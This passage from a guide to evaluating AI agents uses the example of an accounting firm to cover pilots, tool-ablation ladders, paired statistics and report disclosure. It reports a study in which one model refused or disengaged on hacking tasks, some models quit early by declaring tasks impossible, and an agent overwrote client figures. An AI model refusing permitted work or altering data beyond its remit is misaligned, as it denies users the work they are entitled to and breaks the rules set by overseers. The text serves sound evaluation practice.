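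In normal use, staff can also answer the agent's questions, but nobody answers in an automated test. METR's guidelines for bringing out a model's abilities (2024) list waiting for confirmation among the failures that have little to do with capability. The prompt should tell the agent to carry on without help, and the report should mention this difference from normal use.

An evaluator fixes the configuration by recording the exact model, prompts, tool definitions, limits and marking rule before seeing any scores, so that the scores can't influence these choices. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering such plans in advance. The checklist in UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also includes choosing a baseline and a type of analysis, and running a pilot.

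### What the pilot should check

The firm's test has 200 questions, and the pilot uses 20 others. One pilot question asks how a client's operating margin changed from 2024 to 2025, leaving out one-off costs. The margin was 11.0% in 2024. In 2025 the client had revenue of £52.5 million and an operating profit of £4.62 million, a margin of 8.8%. But a board paper in the document store mentions a one-off restructuring charge of £1.05 million. Adding it back gives a margin of 10.8%, so the right answer is a fall of 0.2 percentage points, not 2.2.

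**A known solution passes.** The evaluator repeats an accountant's solution with the agent's tools and submits the answer. If the marking program rejects "down 0.2 points" because it accepts only "−0.2", the test is at fault. The evaluator should also submit the wrong answer, 2.2, to check that the program rejects it.

Working inside the agent's environment, the evaluator checks that every tool responds by reading a known cell in the workbook, running a short Python program and searching for a phrase that appears in only one document. A deliberately faulty call to each tool shows whether the agent would get a useful error message.

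To check that call errors are rare, the evaluator counts rejected calls separately for each tool. If the harness rejects 45 of 500 calls, and 40 of the 45 are spreadsheet calls without a sheet name, the spreadsheet tool's definition is probably unclear.

Reading transcripts can show whether a model really attempted the tasks, which counts of tool calls and formatting errors can miss. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 attempts by nine anonymised models at hacking tasks. Nearly every message from one model, B4, contained a tool call, and hardly any calls in the study had formatting errors. But B4 called the answer-submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, often just to write that it couldn't comply. In at least 30% of its attempts, it did not engage with the task at all.

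In the same study, some models stopped making tool calls early, after declaring a task impossible or giving the user instructions. Two models hardly used their hidden reasoning even though the researchers had set it to "high", so a pilot should also check that the settings take effect.

Transcripts can also reveal leaked answers. Suppose the document store contains a memo in which an accountant has already calculated the 10.8% margin. An agent that copies it has shown that it can search but not that it can analyse accounts. The evaluator should remove such memos before the test if staff normally ask questions that nobody has answered yet, but keep them if staff often ask for earlier results.

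### Sorting the failures

METR divides failures into three kinds, though it calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses":

- A *spurious* failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. In the example, the harness might cut off the end of the question.
- A *real* failure has no obvious fix, such as not recognising that a restructuring charge is a one-off cost.
- A *tradeoff* has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every figure twice may run out of time, but checking less would let more mistakes through.

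METR advises evaluators to fix spurious failures even when they appear in the final test, and to leave in the real ones that remain after a good-faith effort on practice tasks. This advice makes sense for estimating what a determined user could get from a model, but the accounting firm has a different aim. If the product itself cuts off long questions, the firm's staff will have the same problem, so the evaluator should count those failures and repair only faults that the test introduced.

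Checking only the failures would also raise the score, because the evaluator would find wrongly rejected answers but not wrongly accepted ones. When Nadgir and colleagues repaired CORE-Bench, they had language models look for valid solutions among the answers marked wrong and for faulty methods or calculations among those marked right. People then reviewed the flagged tasks and all the failures.

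An evaluator who repairs a fault needs to repeat every run the fault affected, including the successful ones. Rerunning only the failures gives the model a second chance at questions it got wrong by bad luck.

### A ladder of runs

The full score doesn't show which tools the agent needs. To find out, the evaluator can start without tools and add them one at a time, keeping the model, harness and limits the same. Every run includes the client's main accounts as text in the prompt, because otherwise the tool-free run would only test guessing.

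| Run | Score | What the step identifies |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 51% | What the model can do by reading and written arithmetic |
| Interpreter | 60% | The gain from running calculations |
| Interpreter and document search | 75% | The gain from facts outside the main accounts, once the model can run calculations |
| Full set, with the spreadsheet | 76% | The gain from working in the client's workbook, once the model has the other two tools |

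When an evaluator removes a tool, the agent has to lose access to what the tool provides. If the documents are also on the server that runs Python, the agent can read them with code in the "interpreter" run, and the ladder will understate the value of document search. The prompt also shouldn't mention missing tools, because the agent may waste time trying to call them.

The ladder seems to show that document search is worth 15 points and the interpreter 9. But the evaluator could have added search first:

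| | No document search | Document search |
|---|---|---|
| No interpreter | 51% | 54% |
| Interpreter | 60% | 75% |

In this order, search adds 3 points and the interpreter then adds 21. The tools are more useful together because the model must both find the restructuring charge and get the division right. In each ladder, the gain from the second tool includes the whole benefit of combining them.

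One tool can also substitute for another. The spreadsheet adds only 1 point at the top of the ladder, perhaps because the model can already do the same sums in Python. It could add much more for a customer who doesn't allow Python.

One remedy is to average a tool's gain over every order in which the tools could be added. With these two tools, the average is 15 points for the interpreter and 9 for search. This gives each order equal weight, but a firm deciding whether to pay for the interpreter needs the gain for its own situation, which is 21 points if it already has search and 9 if it has neither tool and can afford only the interpreter.

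With three tools, an evaluator can often test all eight possible combinations. Six tools have 64 combinations, so the evaluator can instead test the model with no tools, with each tool alone, with all six, and with five of the six, leaving out a different one each time. This takes 14 runs of the test.

### Is a nine-point gain real?

The interpreter raised the score from 51% to 60% on the same 200 questions. The results for each question look like this:

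| | Right with the interpreter | Wrong with the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 90 | 12 |
| **Wrong without it** | 30 | 68 |

A paired comparison works with the change on each question. That change is +1 if the model got the question right only with the tool, −1 if it got it right only without the tool, and 0 otherwise. Let *b* = 30 be the number of gains, *c* = 12 the number of losses and *n* = 200 the number of questions. The average change is

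$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{30-12}{200} = 0.09,$$

or 9 percentage points. The standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2} = \frac{\sqrt{0.21-0.0081}}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.032.$$

The variance of the changes is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The square is 1 for the 42 questions whose result changed and 0 for the rest, so the average square is 42/200 = 0.21. The variance is therefore 0.21 − 0.09² ≈ 0.202, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.45. Dividing this by √200 gives the standard error of the average change, about 3.2 points, as in the general formula in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). The 95% interval is 9 ± 1.96 × 3.2 points, or roughly 3 to 15.

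An evaluator who had only the two totals would have to treat the runs as independent. The standard error would then be about 4.9 points and the interval would run from about −1 to 19, so the gain could be due to chance. Pairing the runs by question reduces the standard error because many questions are easy or hard with or without the tool, and their difficulty cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends publishing the paired differences and their standard errors.

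The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If the firm's 200 questions cover 40 clients, with five questions each, one client's badly organised workbook could lead to wrong answers on all five. With a correlation of 0.2 between changes for the same client, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 1.34, to about 4.3 points, and the interval widens to roughly 1 to 17. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a version of the formula for grouped questions.

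The interval also doesn't show that the interpreter harmed the model on the 12 questions it lost, because some results would change even if the evaluator ran the same configuration twice. Repeating the tool-free run would show how many.

### Which runs should come first?

Suppose the firm is considering three models, three harnesses and all eight combinations of tools. That makes 72 possible configurations. Running 200 questions on each, at $1.10 per question, would cost nearly $16,000.

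The first configuration to run is the one the claim is about, here the product with all its tools. This run costs $220. The firm can stop there if it only wants to know whether this product is good enough. Running the three lower rungs of the ladder, plus search without the interpreter, costs another $880.

To compare two models, the evaluator should run both in each of two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues consider this the minimum for separating the effect of the model from that of the harness. The firm already has results for one of the four model-harness combinations, so the other three cost $660. That brings the total to $1,760, a ninth of the cost of the full grid.

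If that is still too much, using fewer questions is better than leaving out one of the four cells. Halving the number of questions makes the intervals about 40% wider, but with a cell missing, the evaluator can't tell whether the second harness helps one model more than the other.

An evaluator with money left over should spend it on more questions if the claim is about a particular product, but testing with more harnesses may help more if the claim is about the underlying models. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the full set of tests on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost over $47,000, and that using an equal number of tasks from each benchmark could rank the models about as reliably for $19,000.

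### What should a report disclose?

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long agent tasks can't be used to compare models unless testers disclose the harness. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each, for about $216. A model's score varied by 8.5 to 13 points across harnesses, while scores within one harness varied by 2.5 to 5 points across models. By their calculation, the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as the model.

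That ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses Zhang and colleagues compared. They chose models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard, and their weakest harness neither retried failed tool calls nor shortened long histories. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, with less evenly matched models, the harness mattered about a third as much as the model. They don't claim that the ratio holds everywhere. They also count six changes in the order of two models out of a possible nine, but three of the six depend on a half-point gap, which is one attempt in 200.

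The case for disclosure doesn't need so large a ratio, because readers can't tell whether the harness mattered unless they know what it was. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven parts:

- execution, including the machine, network access and time limits
- tools and their error messages
- context and memory
- scheduling, such as when the agent retries or stops
- observability, meaning what the logs record
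- verification of the agent's output
- governance, such as permissions and human approval

This is a good checklist for the harness, but its example is too vague. It describes one configuration as having "task-relevant tools" without naming them, so a reader couldn't rebuild it.

The card also gives little detail about how the tester reaches the model. When Epoch AI tested companies that host open models, some returned empty or cut-off replies, and others allowed shorter replies than they advertised. Newer models had more of these problems. Even for a simple test like GPQA Diamond, four public testing programs use different prompts, and their default randomness settings range from 0 to 1. A report should name the host and the settings, and state how the tester counted technical errors. It should also name any second model that marks the answers or plays the part of a user.

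*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also proposes reporting separately whether an agent completed a task and whether it followed the rules. For example, an accounting agent could give the right margin but overwrite a figure in the client's workbook in the process.

Official guidance is still incomplete. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026) leaves harness and sandbox design to other guides, including a draft from NIST. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that draft covers agents and has a section on analysing and reporting results.

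Disclosure may not stop a tester from picking a harness that favours one model, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A written description can also be wrong, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls for standards that software can check and outsiders can score. Publishing the logs and configuration files would help, but a firm can't publish logs that contain its clients' accounts, and a vendor may keep its harness secret. The firm could let an outside auditor read the logs instead.

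A long report is also hard to use. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose concise summaries for this reason among others. For the accounting agent, a one-page table could cover the main points, with the prompts and full settings in an attached file:

| Item | Accounting agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | Staff using the product as sold in October 2026 would get correct answers to at least two-thirds of their routine questions |
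| Tasks | 200 questions about 40 clients, none used in the pilot |
| Model and access | Exact version in the attached file; high reasoning effort; developer's own service; 5–7 October 2026 |
| Harness | The product's own, version 3.2; up to 60 rounds; three tries for a failed tool call; compaction at 200,000 tokens |
| Tools | Spreadsheet program; Python with standard data packages; document search returning ten passages |
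| Environment | Four processor cores; 8 GB of memory guaranteed, 16 GB hard limit; no internet; fresh copy of the client's files for each question |
| Limits | 20 minutes and 2 million tokens per question; three runs out of time, none out of tokens |
| Departures from normal use | Nobody answers the agent's questions; earlier analyses removed from the document store |
| Marking | A program accepts answers within 0.1 percentage points or 0.5% of the amount; an accountant checked 40 results |
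| Pilot | 20 questions; known solutions passed; all tools responded; one marking error fixed |
| Score | 152 of 200 correct (76%), one attempt each; 95% interval 69% to 83%, allowing for several questions per client |
| Rule-breaking | The agent changed the client's original figures in three runs with correct answers, so 149 runs were correct and within the rules |
| Tool effects | No tools 51%; interpreter 60%; search 54%; interpreter and search 75% |
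| Interpreter alone, against no tools | +9 points; 95% interval 1 to 17, allowing for several questions per client |
| Call errors | 212 of 5,300 calls (4%) |
| Failures | 31 accounting mistakes, 9 missed documents, 5 wrong cells, 3 timeouts |
| Leaked answers | A language model checked all 200 transcripts and a person read 60; none found |
| Cost and speed | $1.10 and a median of six minutes per question |
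| Not tested | Other models and harnesses; follow-up questions from staff |

These results support the firm's claim about correct answers, because the lower end of the interval is above two-thirds. If the firm also requires the agent not to change its clients' figures, the relevant score is 149 out of 200, or 74.5%. The lower end of its interval would be about 67%, only just above the target.
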